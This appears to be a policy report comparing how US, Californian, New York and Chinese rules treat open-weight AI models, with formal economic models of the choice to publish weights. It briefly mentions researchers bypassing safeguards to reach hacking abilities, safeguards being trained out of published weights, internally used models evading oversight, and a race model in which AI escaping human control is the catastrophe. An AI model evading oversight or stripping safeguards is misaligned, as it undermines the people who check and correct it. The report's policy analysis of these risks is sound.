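The exemption looked likely to change from the start. Officials had talked of extending the framework to open models, and by 12 August they reportedly planned to add those that reached the frontier. That would have kept the exemption for most open developers and removed it where the risk is greatest. But the framework was still secret when the coalition wrote its letter, so the public could not check whether officials had made the change.

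The administration then took a different approach that depends on the company rather than the model. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

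- internal controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

As Mascellino describes them, none of these commitments depends on how a company releases its models. Meta and Nvidia both develop open models, so the accord appears to cover some models that the August framework exempts. However, the accord calls for monitoring during deployment, and a company can't monitor downloaded copies. The accord is also voluntary and doesn't apply to open developers that didn't sign, including those in China.

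In December the six companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The published commitments do not distinguish between open and closed models, but because each company sets its own standards, Meta could in principle set a different test for the weights it publishes than for the models it hosts. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline and release a model before anyone had audited it.

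### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The June order was voluntary, but ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed a binding restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

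Another US company had reportedly told officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a congressional committee that the temporary controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

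The letter relied on two legal grounds. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might go to military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce sent the letter under its power to notify a single company privately that it needs a licence. BIS had often used such "is informed" letters for chip exports to China, but never to keep every foreign national from using an AI model.

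Both grounds have weaknesses. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered Canadians and Germans too. It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as receiving an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software isn't an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada raised the question of authority in a lawsuit on 23 June.

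Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer because users can distil the model from its answers. This argument is unpersuasive, according to the Harvard Law Review. Programmers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, with much effort, yet the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner the software as a deemed export. The Review's reading of the existing rules seems better, although distillation may well be more dangerous than reconstructing source code.

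If Anthropic had already published the weights, the letter probably would not have covered them. The section on military intelligence applies only to items subject to the regulations, and published software and technology are not. The result under the other ground is less certain because that ground comes from a statute, which Commerce could use to write a new rule for published weights, as it did for gun files. But a private letter to one company would have been a weak way to make such a rule.

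Sending weights privately to one foreign customer is therefore the clearest case of an export, and offering that customer hosted access is a doubtful one. Oddly, giving the weights to the whole world puts them outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review lists this exclusion as a "plausible out" even for Anthropic. That seems optimistic, since Anthropic had distributed the models' answers widely but never the models themselves.

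The timing of publication would matter a great deal, because Commerce could send a letter while a developer's weights are still unpublished. The developer would argue that uploading them is publication, and Commerce would argue that it is an unlicensed export. Courts in the encryption cases accepted that source code can be speech, but they never finally settled how far the government can control its publication. Model weights are a harder case because people can't read them.

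The export exclusion gives developers a stronger incentive to publish weights than the August framework does, because export orders are mandatory and the framework's review is voluntary. After one such order, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight. If the weights had been public, those customers could have run the models elsewhere. But publishing them would also have made the original problem worse, since people with the weights can train the safeguards away. In this case, the rule exempts releases that would worsen the risk behind it.

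### California and New York

Two states regulate frontier models without exempting open ones. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) both set thresholds for computation and revenue. New York's legislature passed a somewhat different bill in 2025, but the final law follows California's closely.

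| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | August 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Closed, state-of-the-art, national security risk |
| Which developers have the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Those that volunteer |
| Open weights | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
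| Internal use | Developer must assess catastrophic risks and report to the state | Developer's safety framework must address it | Limits on staff access during the review |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | No duty reported |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
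| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Previewed 4 August 2026 |

SB 53 covers open models because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also summarise its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

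Open developers can carry out these duties. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Open developers objected strongly, although a later amendment limited the duty to copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and its duty to protect weights from theft covers only "unreleased" weights, which avoids the awkwardness of the EU's cybersecurity duty.

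SB 53 is also stricter about marginal risk than the Diffusion Rule was. A developer can ignore the risk from information a model provides only if similar information is already public from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a large general-purpose model. So a developer can't excuse a model that explains how to make a weapon on the grounds that a rival's open model does too. This stops each release from lowering the standard for the next. But a developer may have to treat a release as dangerous even when withholding it would protect nobody.

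The Act covers some models that a company never releases. It applies to a developer once the developer begins training a frontier model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Their frameworks must also address the risk that a model used internally might evade oversight. Some of the terms that trigger these duties remain undefined.

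The thresholds in these laws can favour some open developers, although the laws don't mention openness as a reason for lighter treatment. DeepSeek's V3, a strong open model from late 2024, used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about one-thirtieth of the amount that would bring it under either law. A company that crossed the computation threshold would still avoid most duties if its revenue were below $500 million. These advantages depend on computation and revenue, so closed developers can get them too, and a large company can't obtain them by publishing its weights.

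The state laws are useful for comparison. Under SB 53, a company has the same duties whether or not it publishes its model's weights, so the law would be a poor explanation if more American companies had begun publishing frontier weights in 2026.

The state laws may not last in their current form. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules, and the White House proposed a single national standard in March 2026. Meanwhile, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out SB 53 to influence AI policy well beyond the state. If Congress replaced the state laws with something like the August framework, large American developers of open models would no longer have their main legal duties to publish safety information.

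### A lighter burden or a government seal

People in the industry disagree about whether the August exemption helps open developers. The simplest view is that it does, because they can release a model without waiting up to a month, securing it or limiting their own staff's use. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a review of closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

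That burden is heavier than "voluntary" suggests. After the letter to Anthropic, any company with a powerful closed model had reason to stay on good terms with the government. Mayer Brown describes another developer that showed its new models to officials in June and, at their request, released them first to a small group of approved partners. The company called this a short-term step. A developer that had already published its weights couldn't have limited its release this way.

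The exemption could also give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", according to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser who co-wrote *Red Teaming AI Policy* and spoke to Axios. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration was more worried about a few closed companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition. But Chinese companies weren't going to volunteer anyway, so any boost would have to come from American rivals being slowed down, and American companies that publish weights have the same exemption.

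On the other view, the review works as a seal of approval that open developers can't get. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal help with cybersecurity and becoming trusted partners, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards when most of an industry joins. If that happened here, a hospital or bank might prefer a reviewed model simply because the choice would be easier to defend after something went wrong.

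Smaller open developers also had less chance to influence the rules. The administration generally left them out of its discussions, according to Stan. But staff from Nvidia, a larger open developer, took part in the August meetings, and the company's chief executive had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

The seal of approval is still mostly a prediction. The order gives officials access to a model but doesn't provide for a certificate, and because the framework is secret, private customers will find it hard to know what a review involved. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure are the most likely exceptions, because the government helps choose who gets early access. The lighter burden is more concrete, but it helps few companies. The framework covers only state-of-the-art models, so an open developer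 well behind the frontier would have had nothing to submit even without the exemption. A small company with a weaker closed model also avoids the delay of a review, but it has no approval to show its customers.

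## What Chinese rules exempt

China's main rule on generative AI has no exemption for open models, but its duties begin when a company offers a service to the public in China, so a developer that only publishes weights mostly falls outside it. Export rules that China proposed in October 2026 would treat open releases more lightly than private sales of the same technology.

### Services for the public

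The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which are binding despite their name, took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content, issued them with six other bodies, including the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, according to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*.

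Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through a programming interface. It excludes companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The Measures therefore don't apply to a bank that runs a model only for its staff, or to a company whose chatbot serves only foreigners.

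The April 2023 draft would have covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public in China. The final text dropped "develops" and covers only companies that serve the public directly, as PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) points out. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final version more tolerant of immature services and more concerned with encouraging innovation. Both changes help open developers, though neither was specific to open source. The narrower scope helps because a developer serves the public only indirectly when someone else turns its weights into a chatbot.

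This scope suits a rule that is largely about content. Providers must keep their services from producing material that, for example, incites subversion or undermines national unity, and published weights produce nothing until someone runs them. The scope suits other risks less well, because a criminal can download a model and use it to help with cyberattacks without offering anyone a service.

### From published weights to a public chatbot

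Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly, so it covers most public chatbots. For the algorithm filing, the company submits a description online within ten working days of launch. A separate filing for generative AI services is more demanding because the company must complete it before launch. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the application before the national office does.

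A technical document from February 2024 set out what the assessment involves, and a national standard in force since November 2025 builds on it. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and copyright infringement. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. The company must also check a sample of its training data by hand.

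A company that builds on a service someone else has filed, usually through an API, only has to register with the local office. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered ones.

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu trains a language model and publishes the weights, and a travel company wants a chatbot for its customers.

| What happens | File or register? | Test? | Label output? |
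|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up publishes the weights and runs no service | No | No | No |
| The start-up also runs its own public chatbot | File | Yes | Yes |
| The travel company fine-tunes the weights and launches a public chatbot | File | Yes | Yes |
| The travel company connects its app to the start-up's filed service | Register | Relies largely on the start-up's tests | Yes |
| A bank runs the weights for its own staff | No | No | No |

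The travel company might also install the weights on its own servers without changing them. *China’s AI Landscape*, a newsletter analysis of the registry, groups companies that do this with those that use a programming interface. It groups companies that fine-tune open models with those that train their own. If local offices use the same grouping, even slight fine-tuning could require a full filing instead of a registration. This gives the travel company a reason to prefer the start-up's hosted service to its weights.

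The labelling duty also applies to services. Since September 2025, providers have had to attach visible labels to many kinds of AI-generated content and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The start-up could make this easier by building labelling tools, but it doesn't have to.

Two provisions complicate the first row of the table. A 2022 rule on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text as well as faked images and voices, puts some duties on "technical supporters" that supply technology to a service, including filing their algorithms. The start-up would be a technical supporter if it adapted its model for the travel company under a contract. If it only posted weights online for strangers, it would have a good argument that it isn't one, but the rule wasn't written with this case in mind.

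The other complication is training data. The Interim Measures make service providers responsible for using lawfully sourced data, but the travel company cannot inspect the data the start-up used. The 2024 document dealt with this by telling companies building on someone else's foundation model to choose one that its developer had already filed. An open developer that wanted Chinese businesses to use its weights in public products therefore had a commercial reason to file, even if it had no legal duty to.

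### Draft laws and voluntary frameworks

China has no general AI law. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes a series of Chinese rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

The Cybersecurity Law is binding, and amendments in force since January 2026 mention AI for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting research, computing infrastructure and training data, and to improving ethical rules and safety supervision. It creates no specific duties for model developers and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

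Scholars have gone further in proposals that have no legal force. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui, has published several versions of a model AI law. The 2024 version offers open-source developers two kinds of relief:

- Someone who gives away code modules for AI development, and publicly explains what they do and what risks they carry, would bear no legal liability for them.
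- Someone who gives away a complete AI system as open source could have their liability reduced or removed, but only if they could show that they had a compliance system meeting national standards and had taken suitable safety measures.

Under the second provision, the model law would make open developers produce evidence of good governance to get any relief, whereas the EU excuses them from some paperwork. This condition suits the risk of an irreversible release better, but hobbyists and small laboratories would find it hardest to meet. The model law would also require permits for AI on a "negative list" of higher-risk types. Its open-source clause deals with liability, so an open model on the list would presumably still need a permit.

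A rival draft from March 2024, by a group that included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, puts its heaviest duties on "critical AI". That class includes foundation models above a certain scale, as well as AI in critical infrastructure.

Chinese cybersecurity and standards bodies published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is also not binding, in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The framework recognises that openness can add to risk, because flaws in an open foundation model can spread to the products that other companies build on it, and criminals can more easily adapt the model for their own purposes. The framework matters in practice because standards may follow from it, as the CAC's filing requirements also began as technical guidance.

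On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training and release, which the Interim Measures don't cover. But the announcement is a plan and doesn't settle whether open developers would have the same duties as closed ones.

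### The October 2026 export rules

Officials had been considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models for months. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* said the talks covered both open and closed models, but stressed that officials had published no rule. The only written proposal was an unofficial one from a round table of legal scholars.

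On 16 October China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export (the restricted class). The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology that has already been open-sourced or described in a published paper. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business magazine Caixin, reports that the restricted class includes models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights).

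New open releases would count as exports but would get automatic licences. In an interview published by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesman said these licences allow export more or less as soon as the company reports it. He also explained how the ministry would treat other ways of serving foreign customers with a restricted model.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the proposal |
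|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence |
| A copy on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A copy installed elsewhere abroad | Ordinary export licence |
| Newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The Chinese rules treat hosted access most lightly, the reverse of the US framework of August 2026. But a developer that wants foreigners to run their own copies would find it easier to publish the weights than to license them to one customer. American export law has the same odd feature, though it is harder to defend in the Chinese rules. The ministry justified the controls partly by the danger of hostile groups acquiring AI that can attack critical systems, and published weights are available to those groups too.

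Besides restricting the export of some technologies, the proposal would prohibit the export of others, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code. The ban would also cover models of any size trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told the account that companies could not export prohibited technology at all. Automatic licences would therefore probably not help a developer publish such a model. The ministry's spokesman gave no grounds on which officials could refuse an automatic licence for a restricted model.

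The catalogue was a proposal, with comments due by 15 November, but an interim duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there, among other cases. Companies must name the recipient, the destination and the expected value, which makes sense for a private contract but not for a file that anyone can download.

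Officials still seem to apply the duty to open releases. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The companies had not immediately commented, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If the report is right, registration gave the government notice of the releases but didn't stop them. Officials could later use the same procedure to hold back a release.

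### What a developer gains by opening a model

The domestic rules give Chinese developers little reason to publish weights. A company that runs a public chatbot in China has to file it whether or not it publishes the model, and most well-known developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, run one. To avoid filing, a developer that publishes its weights would also have to shut down its public service in China. A company that serves only foreign customers is outside the Interim Measures even if it doesn't publish its weights.

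Baidu followed a closed strategy before it began to release the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. A wish to avoid filing can't explain the change, because Baidu already had a public chatbot that still had to follow the rules after it opened the models.

The exclusion does matter to developers that have no public service, such as university groups and laboratories that publish research models. Without it, they might have to test a model for political content before uploading it. It may also have helped start-ups publish early models before they were ready to run a service. But these developers probably had little to gain from keeping their models closed, so the exclusion may have let them publish without affecting their choice between open and closed.

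China specialists give other reasons for the number of open Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that open weights and low prices spread Chinese models abroad, and that wide use then helps developers improve them. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) emphasises China's shortage of computing power and how open models help domestic chipmakers, who can design chips for them. Both explanations would hold even if open and closed models had the same legal duties.

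The specialists disagree more about whether Beijing will keep allowing these releases. Cheung and Wang expected a tiered system in which basic models could be released freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would be limited to domestic use. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The October proposal fits Webster's view somewhat better because, although it has tiers, it would send even very large open models through an automatic procedure. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) said that Chinese laboratory leaders had reported no pressure to close their models that summer, but warned that the consensus for open weights might be less durable than they believed.

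DeepSeek has since adopted a stricter procedure. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, it must approve hosted service and the release of weights separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that the company will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. Neither the Interim Measures nor the automatic export licence requires this marginal-risk test.

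## Formal models of the choice to open or close

An exemption gives a developer a reason to publish a model's weights, but the developer also has to consider lost revenue and its rivals. Formal models represent these considerations as payoffs, so that the choice with the highest payoff can be calculated.

### A model with an openness threshold

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a simplified version of the EU's exemption. Their model has a developer, which owns a general-purpose model, and a fine-tuner, which adapts it for a particular use. The events happen in this order:

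1. The regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source, and what it will cost a developer to release a model that falls short.
2. The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how open to make the model.
4. The fine-tuner decides whether to adopt the model and how much to improve it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | Openness, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public, no restrictions) |
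| θ | The openness at which a model qualifies as open source |
| p | The regulatory cost of releasing a model below θ |
| α₀ | The model's performance before fine-tuning |
| α₁ | Its performance afterward, which also equals the revenue it earns |
| δ | The developer's share of revenue from a closed model |
| ε | The developer's benefit from openness, such as a better reputation, per unit of performance |
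| c | The cost of running the model, per unit of performance |

A model that customers can reach only through a hosted service has an openness just above 0. The developer's profit is:

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, where p applies only if ω < θ

In the term in square brackets, the developer trades its share of revenue for reputation as the model becomes more open. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with both openness and performance. The next term is the hosting cost, which falls as users start to run the model themselves.

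The fine-tuner's profit is:

[1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The middle term is the cost of improving the model. It is divided by ω, so improvement is cheap for an open model and almost impossible for a closed one. The fine-tuner does best by raising performance to α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

Proposition 3 of the paper gives the regulatory cost at which the developer is indifferent between staying closed and opening just enough to qualify:

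p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

If the cost is below the point at which the developer is indifferent between opening and closing the model, the developer keeps it closed and pays. That point rises with the threshold for counting as open source and with the model's initial performance, so under a demanding definition the developer opens the model only if doing so avoids a large cost.

The proof of this formula assumes that the model reaches the same final performance whether it is open or closed. But elsewhere in the paper, a closed model gets almost no fine-tuning. The formula therefore overstates the benefit of staying closed, and comparing the open and closed profits directly is safer.

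### A worked example

Suppose the firms split revenue evenly (δ = 0.5), the reputational benefit is 0.1, the running cost is 0.01 and a model qualifies as open source at θ = 0.3. Initial performance is 0.1 for a weak model and 1 for a strong one.

If the developer keeps the weak model closed, it earns 0.5 × 0.1 in revenue and pays 0.01 × 0.1 to run it, which leaves 0.049 before the regulatory cost, p. If it opens the model to 0.3, the fine-tuner raises performance to about 0.197. The developer then receives 0.38 × 0.197, pays 0.03 for the release and about 0.001 for hosting, and keeps 0.0435. It therefore opens the model once p exceeds 0.0055.

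| | Weak model (α₀ = 0.1) | Strong model (α₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance if opened to 0.3 | 0.197 | 1.097 |
| Developer's profit if closed, before p | 0.049 | 0.490 |
| Developer's profit if opened | 0.0435 | 0.109 |
| Regulatory cost at which it opens | 0.0055 | 0.381 |
| That cost as a share of closed profit | 11% | 78% |
| Fine-tuner's profit, closed and then opened | 0.050, 0.096 | 0.500, 0.678 |
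| Indifference point under Proposition 3 | 0.053 | 0.43 |

Neither developer would go beyond an openness of 0.3, because more openness would lower its profit. The model therefore predicts that developers who open up to gain an exemption will do the minimum that qualifies.

The strong model's threshold is much higher mainly because of the release cost, which accounts for 0.3 of the 0.381. Qiu and colleagues justify this cost partly by the work of managing safety risks. A strong model plausibly needs more testing, but uploading it costs little more than uploading a weak one. Without the release cost, the gap between the two models would be much smaller. The strong model's developer would open once p passed about 0.08, or a sixth of its closed profit, and the weak model's developer would open with no regulation at all.

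The example also holds the revenue share fixed, whereas the firms in Qiu and colleagues' model bargain over it. Regulation can change the share they agree on, so the percentages are illustrations rather than predictions.

Still, they give a sense of scale. Yew and colleagues' upper estimate of EU compliance costs is €400,000. If an exemption saved a developer that full amount, it would be enough to make the developer open the weak model only if staying closed earned it less than about €3.6 million. For the strong model, the threshold is about €500,000.

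### Four possible outcomes

In one of the paper's examples, regulation leaves both firms better off. Without it, the developer keeps a weak model closed and each firm earns about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and a regulatory cost of 0.05, the developer opens the model and earns 0.0575, while the fine-tuner earns 0.109. The firms couldn't reach this outcome alone because they agree on how to split revenue before the developer chooses how open to be. The new bargain gives the developer 97 percent of the revenue from a closed model. Without the regulatory cost, the developer could accept that share, keep the model closed and earn 0.092, so its promise to open the model wouldn't be credible.

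When the model is already strong, the fine-tuner can gain at the developer's expense. In the worked example, a regulatory cost of 0.4 would lead the strong model's developer to open it, cutting the developer's profit from 0.49 to 0.109 and raising the fine-tuner's from 0.5 to 0.678. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta, which gave up licensing revenue on its Llama models while outsiders built improved versions such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

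With a cost of 0.2, the strong model's developer would pay the 0.2 and keep the model closed. The fine-tuner may also be worse off, because the developer bargains for a larger share of the revenue.

**The developer withdraws** when every way of releasing the model loses money. If the threshold were 0.4 and the cost 0.5, the strong model's developer would lose about 0.02 by releasing it open and 0.01 by releasing it closed, so it would release nothing.

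A regulator that wants to strengthen the incentive to open models without relaxing its definition of open source has to make compliance more expensive for closed models. Qiu and colleagues suggest increasing the regulatory cost with a model's performance, so that developers of strong models can't simply absorb it. This makes sense if openness is good, but it would most strongly encourage the release of the most capable models, which could also do the most harm. The EU Act does the reverse, because models with systemic risk lose the exemption.

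Qiu and colleagues' model can help predict whether an exemption will change a developer's behaviour, but it can't be used to judge whether the exemption is wise. It treats openness and performance as benefits and has no term for misuse, accidents or the inability to recall a released AI model. The researchers acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks.

The regulator in this model also announces a rule and never revises it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) examines regulators that choose a new rule after each release. A developer can then benefit from releasing a model that nobody uses, because its availability changes which rule the regulator prefers. The paper doesn't show that this has happened in a real market. The US AI Diffusion Rule would have made something similar possible, since publishing a strong model would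 have freed weaker closed ones from export controls.

### Rivals and customers

Qiu and colleagues leave out competing developers. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a winner-takes-all race in which each developer cares only about its position relative to its strongest rival. A developer that opens its model gets outside help, such as bug fixes and new recruits, but its rivals also learn from the model. It opens the model only if this help benefits it more than the release benefits its strongest rival.

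Suppose the leader has made 10 units of progress and a follower has made 6. If the follower opens its model, it gains 2 units and the leader gains 0.5, so the gap narrows from 4 to 2.5. If the leader opens its model, it gains 2 units and the follower gains 3, so the gap narrows from 4 to 3. Judged by the gap, only the follower should open its model. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that exemptions like the EU's don't necessarily account for a developer's position in the race.

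*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) similarly concludes that a company has more reason to stay closed when it has a larger lead over open alternatives. A company with a large lead may even want to make the open-source community less efficient to slow its rivals down.

All three formal models are consistent with the strongest AI models tending to stay closed, but their implications differ for a capable model from a company that is behind. In Qiu and colleagues' model, high performance is a reason to keep it closed, whereas in the race model the company's position is a reason to open it. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 fits the race model better, though one release is weak evidence for either.

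*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets aside differences in capability and examines how openness affects a developer's ability to keep customers. In its model, a developer sells access to a company that builds an application, and a rival developer enters in a second period. Openness makes the first developer's model easier to adapt now, but the published information also makes it easier for the company to switch to the rival's model later. The company also gains experience that is useful only with the first model. It stays with the first developer if that experience saves it at least as much as the published information would save it with the rival.

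The developer chooses among three strategies, depending on how much the customer learns from using the model:

- If the customer learns little, the developer opens the model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave.
- If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but limits openness to make switching harder.
- If the customer learns a great deal, the developer lowers its fee to encourage use, and can then afford to be more open without losing the customer.

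Openness can therefore fall and then rise as learning becomes more important. Qiu and colleagues explain partial openness differently. In their account, a developer partly opens a weak model so that someone else will improve it.

A rule that required full openness could reduce total welfare when a developer is using the third strategy. The developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would have no reason to offer a low fee. With Xu and colleagues' illustrative parameters and a learning strength of 0.26, the requirement would cut the customer's work on adapting the model by 42 percent in the first period and raise it by only 4 percent in the second. Total welfare would fall by about 3 percent. Welfare falls only when the learning strength is between roughly 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value their analysis allows. Below that range, the requirement leaves welfare unchanged or improves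 it.

An exemption is less likely than a requirement to have this effect, because a developer can decline it. This difference disappears if the rules for closed models are so expensive to follow that no developer would keep a model closed.

The two models differ most in what a developer loses by releasing its weights. In Qiu and colleagues' model it loses revenue at once, while in Xu and colleagues' it can keep charging for hosted access but risks losing customers later. Xu and colleagues' assumption fits a company like Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and also sells access to them through its own cloud. Even a modest exemption might persuade such a company to release its weights. A developer without a cloud business is closer to Qiu and colleagues' assumption and would need a larger saving.

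### Openness and the speed of the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks whether openness could slow the development of dangerous AI. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each wants to win a commercial prize by arriving first, but faster research raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all of them. The catastrophe is AI escaping human control, not people misusing published weights.

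In Gan's main scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If they set a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't estimates of actual risk.

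The laboratories race because each can win the prize by getting ahead and bears only a third of the danger its own research adds. If all of them published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead. They would also share one frontier, so each laboratory's research would bring forward the arrival date and the danger for all of them. Each would then give earlier arrival and danger the same weights as a common rule, and they would slow to the coordinated pace.

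Current exemptions are far from this ideal. They reward developers for publishing a finished model's weights, which developers can do months after making the discoveries behind the model and without explaining them. Gan notes that part of the race returns when a laboratory delays publication or keeps any research private, and that foreign rivals can also use published findings.

The result also holds only if every laboratory takes part, but exemptions let each developer choose. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, the leader would often refuse. An exemption might then lead only the followers to publish, which would help them catch up without removing the leader's reason to race.

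### Which firm should have the safety duties?

When rules exempt open-weight developers, most of the duties can fall on the companies that build products, as they do under China's rules on generative AI. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this arrangement can make products less safe.

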